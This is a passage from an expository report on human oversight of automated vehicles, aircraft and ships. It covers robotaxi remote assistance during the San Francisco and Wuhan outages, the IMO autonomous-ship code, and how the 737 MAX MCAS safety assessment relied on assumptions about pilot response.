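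Even a correct pull-up can create a new danger, such as a collision with an aircraft above. Burns's team developed a combined system that can choose among nine manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft, including pushing the nose down, and checks that none of them leads into the ground. The laboratory later reported that it still lacked a suitable encrypted data link to connect the aircraft.

False activations are harder to avoid in large aircraft. A fighter's system can wait until the last second because the aircraft can pull up sharply. A loaded transport climbs slowly, so its system has to act much earlier, when the pilot may already have a good plan to turn away. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* addresses this with a system that predicts three or five escape paths, including turns. The system acts only when terrain blocks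 all of them, and takes the path with the longest time before impact, with a safety margin. For light aircraft, FAA-sponsored research concluded that regulators must ensure such a system is very unlikely to behave unsafely and limit needless activations in normal flying.

### Who should have the last word?

In discussing whether airliners could use automatic ground-collision avoidance, NLR notes that pilots insist they should have final authority. Harel largely agrees with the pilots, and would let automation override a human decision only when immediate action is essential to prevent an accident.

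The Lufthansa flight is good evidence for the view that pilots should be able to override automation. Its crew worked out that the computers were acting on false data, and they had the time and the means to stop them. But a disoriented pilot may mistakenly feel that an automatic recovery is rolling the aircraft the wrong way, and override it. A pilot who intends to crash, as the first officer of the Germanwings airliner did, could also use an override.

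The best arrangement depends on how long the automation needs control. Auto GCAS needs it for a few seconds, and the pilot is unlikely to learn anything in that time that would justify stopping the recovery. Autoland flew the King Air for around 20 minutes, long enough for the weather to change or another aircraft to block the runway. It makes sense to let a conscious crew cancel Autoland, and it would also make sense to let them choose another airport or use the radio without taking back full control.

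For short interventions, an override can require an action that a confused pilot is unlikely to take by accident, such as holding down a separate switch. This would not stop a pilot who was confident but wrong. Removing the override would stop that pilot, but it would also leave a crew like Lufthansa's with no way to stop the descent.

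## Help from people at a distance

Remote staff on the ground cannot pass out in a tight turn or run short of oxygen when a cabin loses pressure. They can also help a vehicle with nobody aboard who can drive it, such as a robotaxi. But they depend on a communications link and on what the vehicle's cameras show, and one person may serve dozens of vehicles. Hazardous conditions can overload the staff and break the link at the same time.

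### Driving, advising and supervising

In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates while watching live video. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself and the person answers a question or suggests a path, as when the worker in the earlier example recognised an empty bag in the road. Fleet supervision means managing many vehicles together, for instance by closing an area to all of them.

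| | Remote driving | Remote assistance | Fleet supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Live video from one vehicle, and its speed | Camera views from a vehicle that has requested help | A map of all the vehicles, with alerts and weather |
| What they can command | Steering, brakes and accelerator | An answer, a permission or a suggested path | Where vehicles may go, and whether they operate at all |
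| If the link is slow | Steering and braking get worse within a fraction of a second | The vehicle waits longer, often while stationary | A few seconds make little difference |
| If the link fails | The vehicle must stop or drive itself | The vehicle must decide alone or keep waiting | Vehicles follow their last instructions and miss new ones |

One company may use all three. Waymo says its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

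Wrong advice can still cause a crash. In early 2026, US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and all claimed that their driving software would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this. The claim is hard to accept without evidence, because a car requests help when its software is unsure, and the same software would have to recognise bad advice. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination.

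### What delay does

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each command takes time to travel back. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. If commands take as long to travel back, the total delay is about 300 or 500 milliseconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4 or 7 metres in that time. On a dry road, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop within 60 metres from speeds of up to 73 kilometres an hour. An extra half-second of delay lowers that limit to 65.

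Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, but the car has drifted further by the time the command arrives. The video doesn't show the correction straight away, so the driver may steer more and make the car swing too far right. In a 2019 simulator study with 28 people, Neumeier and colleagues found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made driving worse. This is a good reason not to let people steer at speed over a link with that much delay, but it doesn't show that sending advice to a stationary car over the same link is unsafe.

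With longer delays, people change how they work. In 1963, Sheridan and Ferrell had people operate a mechanical hand with delays of one to about three seconds. The operators learned to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then move again. This is safe for a robot arm or a slow vehicle on an empty site, but a car in moving traffic cannot pause after every turn of the wheel.

A remote assistant answering a question needs much longer to understand the scene than the signal takes to arrive. In a 2017 experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the cars on a plan of the road. Their placements became more accurate as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The study was about drivers who take over from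 automation, but its participants watched a screen, as a remote assistant does. An assistant who answers within five seconds may therefore know where the other cars are but not how fast they are approaching.

A remote assistant sees the road through the vehicle's cameras, so fog or snow can obscure the assistant's view too. The assistant also cannot feel the tyres slide.

### The San Francisco power cut

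On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

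Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had few problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. After over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

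The stalled cars also held up the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had seen a smaller version of the problem that June, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

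The city identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because suspending the service does not clear cars that have already stalled.

Waymo itself attributes some of the stoppages to the backlog of requests, so that cause is well established, but how many of the 1,593 stops it explains is unknown. Waymo says the total includes ordinary traffic delays, and the city has no access to records of where the stops happened or how long they lasted. The city also cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who deals with one car at a time may tell it to proceed when the car in front is blocking it.

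### One assistant, forty cars

In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often assistants step in, so outsiders cannot calculate the assistants' workload, which could change quickly.

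Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. If each car sends one request an hour, the assistant works 20 minutes of every hour. If each car sends ten, the requests require 200 minutes of work every hour, more than three times what one person can do.

| Requests per car per hour | Work per hour | Average wait before the assistant starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | About 8 seconds |
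| 2 | 40 minutes | About 30 seconds |
| 10 | 200 minutes | About 13 minutes |

When each moving car sends ten requests an hour, the queue grows until it holds most of the cars. The assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, which is as many as 12 moving cars send, so the other 28 are standing still at any given moment. Each car drives for an average of six minutes and then waits for about 14, including the time the assistant takes to answer. About 26 cars are already stationary after a quarter of an hour.

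In practice, assistants share one queue, so a busy city can draw on staff who are serving quiet ones, but this sharing has limits. If all 829 cars had been on the road at once and each had sent ten requests an hour, answering them would have taken 69 people, about as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

Reducing the number of requests helps more than hiring more people to answer them. Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there need less confirmation. One fleet supervisor can then make a decision that assistants would otherwise make hundreds of times. However, a mistake would affect every car in the region, and the remedy works only for hazards that somebody has foreseen.

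At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could add assistants to meet demand, but a colleague could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A California law passed in 2024 requires operators to have, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

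Remote assistants cannot solve some problems. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy traffic in San Francisco during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations and had to be towed.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many cars from Apollo Go, a robotaxi service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and traffic officers and company staff went to the scene. The stoppage stranded passengers, some in the middle of the road. A traffic police officer said in a video that it had affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026).

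The cause is much less clear than in San Francisco. The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) reports that police were still investigating what they called an apparent "system malfunction". Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes an automated message in one car that gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation, but this was an outsider's guess. Baidu had made no public statement when Jiemian published its report.

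The cars almost certainly stopped for the same reason. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down that evening, about one would be expected to break down, and 100 breakdowns would be practically impossible. But a failed network, a crashed central server or a faulty software update could each stop 100 cars at once, and "system failure" could describe any of these.

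A shortage of remote assistants and a lost connection need different remedies. More assistants would have shortened San Francisco's backlog. If Wuhan's cars lost their connection, assistants could not have reached them, and the cars would have needed a second network or the ability to find a safe place to stop without outside help. A disaster could cause both problems at once, since a long power cut can put out traffic lights and drain the backup batteries of mobile phone masts.

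### Drones that lose their link

A drone that loses its link in flight cannot simply stop where it is, so its pilot sets in advance what it will do. A small drone typically hovers for a few seconds in case the link returns, climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to its take-off point and lands. Larger drones may follow a programmed route to a place where the pilot has a good chance of regaining contact. Because the plan is fixed, air traffic controllers who know it can keep other aircraft out of the way.

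Weather can make a preset plan fail. Suppose a drone that flies at 15 metres a second through the air travels 3 kilometres with a 10-metre-a-second wind behind it. The outward flight takes two minutes. If the link then fails, the drone must fly home against the wind at only 5 metres a second over the ground, which takes ten minutes. A pilot who kept enough battery for a two-minute return will lose the drone. A drone that measures the wind can turn back earlier or land somewhere closer, but unless it can also detect smoke, it could still head for a landing place that smoke now covers.

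The preset actions can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its programmed return, and it flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control.

### Ships in heavy weather

Signal delay is a minor problem for a ship in open water. A signal's round trip through a high-orbit satellite takes about half a second, during which a ship travelling at 15 knots moves only 4 metres. Losing the link is a bigger problem, because the ship travels 28 kilometres during an hour-long outage.

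In a storm, officers on the bridge can feel the hull slamming into the waves and slow down or change course. An operator ashore must rely on sensor data. The storm can also disrupt the satellite link, because heavy rain weakens some signals and the ship's rolling makes it harder to keep the antenna pointed at the satellite. A ship that stops its engines may swing side-on to the waves and roll dangerously, and it cannot anchor in deep water. If the link fails, the safest fallback is often to keep the engines running and hold the bow towards the waves, which requires working machinery and automatic steering that does not depend on commands from shore.

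The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, addresses these problems in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). Under the code, designers should state the conditions in which each automated system can work, such as the maximum wind speed and wave height. The ship should measure its own motion, raise an alert when that motion exceeds set limits, and be able to suggest a safer speed or course. Connectivity should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and plans for it should take the weather into account.

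If the ship can no longer stay within its overall limits, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined and assessed in advance. Depending on the risks, it may need several independent fallback states. The code sets goals and lets the designers and the authorities that approve the ship choose the fallback, so the code's usefulness in a storm will depend heavily on how thoroughly they test that choice.

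### What the code asks of the master

The IMO adopted the voluntary code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a binding version would follow by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee ran out of time in May to plan how to collect experience from ships using the code, and put that work on the agenda for its December 2026 session.

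A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, however automated it is, and should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a centre ashore, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at any moment. Each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking command. The master also approves the voyage plan, even if software wrote it, and should receive alerts at all times.

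The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but a centre approved to control one ship may need a fresh review before it adds a second. This approach is far more cautious than assigning 43 robotaxis to each assistant. Alerts about abnormal conditions on more than one ship should count as alarms, which rank second only to emergency alarms.

The hardest provision to meet is that crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over automated functions without risk to the task. Bainbridge's argument applies to them as much as to anyone in a control room, since an operator who has watched a ship steer itself for weeks may lack both the practice and the awareness to take over in a storm. The code partly addresses this problem with a provision that companies should design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but it does not specify how.

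It is also not yet clear how closely a shore centre can replace a ship's bridge. The code allows governments to treat the two as directly associated locations, so that the existing rules on keeping watch can apply ashore. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of shore centres to decide this.

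## How safety assessments count on the pilot

Aircraft certification, like the shipping code, relies on people being ready to take over, and this affects how reliable an aircraft's systems have to be. If a manufacturer assumes that the crew will deal with a failure, it can treat the failure as less severe, and the regulator then allows that failure to happen more often.

### Severity and permitted probability

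Early in an aircraft's design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system does, work out what would happen if it stopped working or acted when it should not, and classify each possible failure by the severity of its effects. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for airliners, gives the highest acceptable probability for a failure in each class.

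| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the crew | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | So much work or distress that they may not do their jobs accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million |
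| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed, with several deaths | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in 1 billion |

With rare exceptions, a single fault must never be able to cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft's nose down, and the aircraft will crash unless somebody intervenes. If the engineers assume that the pilots won't correct it, they must class the failure as catastrophic and show that it will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours and that no single fault can cause it. If they assume that the pilots will notice the problem and raise the nose, with some hard work, they may class the failure as only major. The rules then allow it to happen 10,000 times as often, and allow a single broken sensor to cause it.

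The FAA attaches conditions to this credit. The manufacturer should check that the system gives a warning, and that the crew will recognise it and have a reasonable chance of acting correctly in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength. The manufacturer should also consider what would happen if the crew acted late or not at all, and should not use the crew as a substitute for sound design.

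The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If the crew can recognise the warning and the work is not excessive, the analysis may assume that they do what is needed, which in effect sets their failure rate at zero.

Even a small rate of pilot error can be important. If a major failure happens once in 100,000 hours and pilots mishandle it 1 time in 100, they will mishandle it once in 10 million hours. If every such mistake caused a crash, crashes would be 100 times as frequent as the limit for catastrophic failures allows. To stay within that limit, pilots could mishandle no more than 1 in 10,000 of these failures. Many major failures would not lead to a crash even if the crew did nothing, but classifying the others as major depends on an extremely reliable pilot.

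### Controllability in cars

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the possible injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability, which is how likely the driver and anyone else involved are to avoid harm. The three ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. The table shows the result for a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

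| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Nearly all | None |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Fewer than 90% | D |

As in aviation, a more optimistic view of the human leads to a less demanding requirement. But a car manufacturer that chooses C1 is making a testable claim. If each driver has a probability p of coping, then n drivers will all cope with probability pⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can cope therefore takes 29 drivers with no failures, and showing that at least 99% can takes 299. Few companies test that many people for a single fault, so engineers often have to rely on judgement.

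The rating also depends on what the driver is doing. An attentive driver may easily correct a small steering fault, but the same fault would take the car into the next lane if the driver were reading while a Level 3 system drove. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but cannot cope with the conditions, such as a camera in fog.

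### MCAS and the four assumptions

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a failure that Boeing had classed as major. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the aircraft were American. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses the preliminary findings from both crashes to examine what Boeing had assumed about pilots.

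The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings, was already high. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

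MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Two other switches, the cutout switches, disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

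Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. In line with FAA rules and guidance, it made four assumptions:

1. The crew will readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls, for instance by trimming.
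4. The crew will follow the procedures they have memorised for dealing with the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight-control systems on all its models. It concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabiliser" and carry out the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. It therefore classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

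Boeing had also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It repeated the pilot evaluations and kept the same hazard class.

The tests reproduced the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, but not a fault that might trigger it. A broken angle-of-attack sensor, for example, would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and make the two pilots' speed and height displays disagree. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to measure the response to MCAS whatever the cause. But pilots in service would also have to deal with the other effects of that cause, while the tests measured how they responded to a clear problem without other alerts.

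A simulator session in 2012 had suggested that pilots might respond too slowly to unwanted MCAS activation. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the outcome as catastrophic.

### How three crews responded

The fault occurred on three flights, each time with the left-hand sensor reading far too high. The stick shaker went off around take-off, and the left-hand displays showed a lower speed and height than the right-hand ones. MCAS started after the crew retracted the flaps.

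The first flight was by Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, and the crew landed safely. They countered several nose-down movements with the trim switches before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, then turned it back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He turned it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, conflicting altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser.

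Lion Air Flight 610 took off on 29 October 2018 in the same aircraft, with a different crew. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's height and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS started again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not operate. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though they only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

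Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to set the cutout switches to "cutout" and leave them there.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use the cutout switches on 10 March 2019. Their faulty sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other. After the first nose-down movement, the captain trimmed only partly back up. He fully countered the second, and the crew discussed the switches and used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up movements from the electric trim, which suggests that they had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total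 for the two crashes to 346, as Aerospace America's *Testing must gauge pilot responses to flight deck alerts* reports.

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the successful crew took several cycles to identify the problem and switched the motor back on once. The crews may have had difficulty partly because MCAS did not look like a typical runaway. It moved the stabiliser for about 10 seconds, stopped when the pilots trimmed, and then started again.

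The NTSB accepted that training and experience affect how a crew responds, but argued that designers should limit the consequences of human error. The memorised procedure worked for the first crew, which is one reason to blame the pilots in the two crashes, but it is hard to treat those crashes as unlucky exceptions. If crews mishandled this fault only 1 time in 100, the chance that at least two out of three would do so is about 1 in 3,400. This assumes that the three crews were independent and that no other crew dealt with the same fault without it becoming known.

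### The seven recommendations

NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once could affect pilots. It was also concerned that manufacturers might have made the same mistake on other aircraft. NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations on 26 September and requested a response within 90 days:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumes an immediate and correct response to unwanted control movements. Boeing should take account of all the alarms pilots might face, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
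2. Require the same for all other airliner types certified in the United States.
3. Tell regulators in other countries about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
4. Develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
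6. Develop design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
7. Require such systems on airliners.

The fourth recommendation is the most fundamental, because manufacturers cannot properly reconsider their assumptions without a good way to check them. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already called existing methods unsatisfactory.

### What the FAA has changed

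Congress acted first, with a December 2020 act that added *Pilot training requirements* to the U.S. Code. Once the FAA has issued certain regulations under the act, it may not certify a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. These assumptions must rest on tests, analysis or other technical evidence, and reflect the scientific consensus. The act also requires new airliners to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first, though Congress later exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the act passed.

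In August 2024, the FAA revised its rules on safety assessment for the first time in decades. The revision, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), mainly deals with hidden failures and inconsistent standards for different systems. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them from the 2019 report.

The guidance published with the rule comes closer to what the NTSB wanted. It replaced a 1988 version and is the source of the conditions on crew credit described earlier. The FAA now advises manufacturers to consider how the number of failures might affect the crew, and to involve pilots and human factors specialists in checking their assumptions. In complex cases, manufacturers may need to confirm the results in a simulator or in flight. This would give a manufacturer good reason to include the stick shaker in a test like Boeing's. But the guidance is voluntary, and it still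 allows the analysis to assume the crew will carry out a task if it is manageable.

In a separate policy, a March 2026 notice titled *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, the FAA asks manufacturers to identify any system that can change an aircraft's path or speed without a command from the crew, and to report significant changes during development. MCAS and its extension to lower speeds both fit these criteria. The policy is interim, and the FAA has extended it twice while working on a permanent rule.

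The FAA also promised new guidance on pilot reaction times. It aimed to issue the guidance by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, but it is unclear whether the agency did so.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the human factors recommendations that followed the crashes. GAMA (2023) grouped its own recommendations under twelve topics, including pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots for tests.

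### Why the pilot is not an independent safeguard

On the MAX, the same broken sensor that triggered MCAS also triggered alarms that made it harder for the pilots to respond. An assessment that treats the pilot as an independent layer of protection does not account for this shared cause.

The probability that automation and the person backing it up both fail is

P(both fail) = P(automation fails) × P(human fails, given that failure)

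Suppose the automation fails once in 100,000 hours, and pilots in general fail to take over properly 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen together once in 10 million hours. But if the automation failed because of ice or fog, and the same conditions make the pilot fail 1 time in 3, both happen together once in 300,000 hours, about 33 times as often. The first rate would just meet the limit for a hazardous failure, while the second would meet only the limit for a major one.

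Not every automation failure happens in bad weather, but a small share is enough to dominate the risk. If ice causes 10% of the failures, the pilot's average chance of failing is

0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/100 ≈ 0.042

which is about four times the figure for ordinary conditions. The icy 10% of failures would account for almost 80% of the cases in which both fail. Testing pilots only in clear weather would miss most of the danger.

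Weather is one of several links between automation failure and human failure. Unreliable speed readings and a loss of cabin pressure can each affect the aircraft and its crew at once. Pilots also get less practice as automation improves, so a very low rate of automation failure may come with a higher rate of human failure.

A second pilot isn't fully independent either. The two share the same displays, training and alarms, and one may accept the other's mistaken diagnosis. In 1983, Swain and Guttmann published a handbook for the US nuclear regulator with simple formulas for this kind of dependence. If each person fails with probability N when working alone, and the dependence between them is moderate, the second person fails after the first has failed with probability

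(1 + 6N) / 7

If N is 1 in 100, this is about 15%. Both people then fail about 1 time in 660, compared with 1 time in 10,000 if their errors were independent. The formula comes from expert judgement, so the exact figure means little, but using the formula is more realistic than multiplying the two error rates.

The FAA guidance covers shared causes. It lists sensors that supply several systems as a possible source of simultaneous failures, and notes that weather can make a failure more severe by making the crew less able to cope. Under the guidance, an assessor should normally assume that the aircraft will meet the conditions it is designed for, such as cloud, instead of multiplying the failure's probability by the small chance of meeting them. But the analysis includes no probability of crew failure, so it cannot be used to calculate how much more likely the crew are to fail in those conditions.

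### How analysts estimate human error

The nuclear industry has tried to calculate human failure rates since the 1960s, using a set of methods called human reliability analysis. In most of these methods, the analyst breaks a job into tasks, gives each task a basic error rate, and adjusts that rate for conditions such as stress, time pressure and poor displays.

One widely used method is HEART, which the British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s. It gives a basic error rate of 0.003, or about 1 in 330, for changing the state of a system by following a procedure with some checking. Each adverse condition has a maximum multiplier m, such as 11 for a shortage of time and 10 for a signal that is hard to pick out from the background. The analyst then judges what fraction a of the full effect applies. With two such conditions,

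error probability = 0.003 × [1 + (m₁ − 1)a₁] × [1 + (m₂ − 1)a₂]

If an analyst assessing a cockpit emergency sets the fractions at 0.4 for time and 0.3 for the signal, the error probability is 0.003 × 5 × 3.7, or about 1 in 18. A colleague who thinks the conditions are worse and chooses 0.8 and 0.6 gets about 1 in 6. Both used the method correctly, and neither has an obvious way to prove the other wrong.

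In a 1997 test by Kirwan and colleagues, 30 analysts estimated error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates were known. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate. For an estimate of 1 in 100, that means a true rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. More than a quarter of the estimates were further off. Estimates this rough may be good enough to find the weakest step in a procedure, but they cannot show that pilots will fail no more than 1 time in 10,000.

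A later international study compared the predictions of 13 teams of analysts with the performance of 14 nuclear plant crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. The teams' estimates for the same action often differed by more than a factor of 10. In one emergency, the crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. One of the 14 crews failed to do so in time when the leak produced its usual signs, but seven failed when a second fault hid the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak. The sample is small, but the results show how much a person's reliability can depend on what else has gone wrong.

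The FAA therefore has good reason to distrust precise figures for crew error, but this does not justify leaving such error out of the calculation. An assessor can repeat the calculation with pilots failing 1 time in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If the aircraft is acceptably safe in all three cases, the exact rate does not matter much. If it is safe only at 1 in 1,000, the design relies too heavily on the pilot. The FAA already recommends this kind of check for other uncertain assumptions.

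Analysts can also look for possible errors without estimating how often they will happen. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for identifying what a qualified crew might do wrong or forget to do, and judging how serious the results would be. Analysts using such a method could have identified failure to use the cutout switches as a dangerous error, though only tests with pilots could show how likely it was.

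### What a valid test needs

Measured response times vary so much that a single standard figure is of little use. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), an evidence review for the FAA, found little published data, partly because manufacturers keep their results confidential.

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Collision alert, after 40 seconds' warning and repeated practice | Under 2 seconds on average |
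| Collision alert in an earlier study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| Alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Autopilot unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds on average, among those who understood it |
| Both engines lose power after a bird strike | 35 seconds (an assumption, for US Airways Flight 1549) |

In the autopilot study, only seven of 16 pilots worked out what had happened. The 18-second average leaves out the nine who never understood the problem, so it makes the group's performance look better than it was. When the display showed that their instructions conflicted with the autopilot, all the pilots responded correctly and more quickly.

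The pilots in a test should be like the ones who will fly the aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues regard professional test pilots as poor predictors of how airline pilots will behave, because test pilots know the systems unusually well and approach problems differently. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* published a guide to choosing representative pilots in December 2025.

The FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed using US airline pilots in the agency's evaluations of new aircraft, but several objected to including pilots from foreign airlines, which Congress now requires. They argued that differences in training, culture and language make the results harder to interpret. One study found that pilots whose first language was not English took longer to respond to failures because of the technical vocabulary. But both MAX crashes happened to airlines outside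 the United States, and if an aircraft will be sold around the world, the evaluations need to measure these differences too.

The failure also has to come as a surprise, because pilots respond less consistently when they don't expect an emergency. Researchers can hide the failure in an otherwise ordinary flight, but they can surprise each pilot only once. Even a surprised pilot is probably less tired and distracted in a simulator than at work, and Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator results as a best case.

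Realistic alarms are easier to provide. The engineers should simulate the original fault, such as a broken sensor, and let it affect every display and warning it would affect in flight. They should repeat the test with other faults that lead to the same hazard, since each may set off different alarms.

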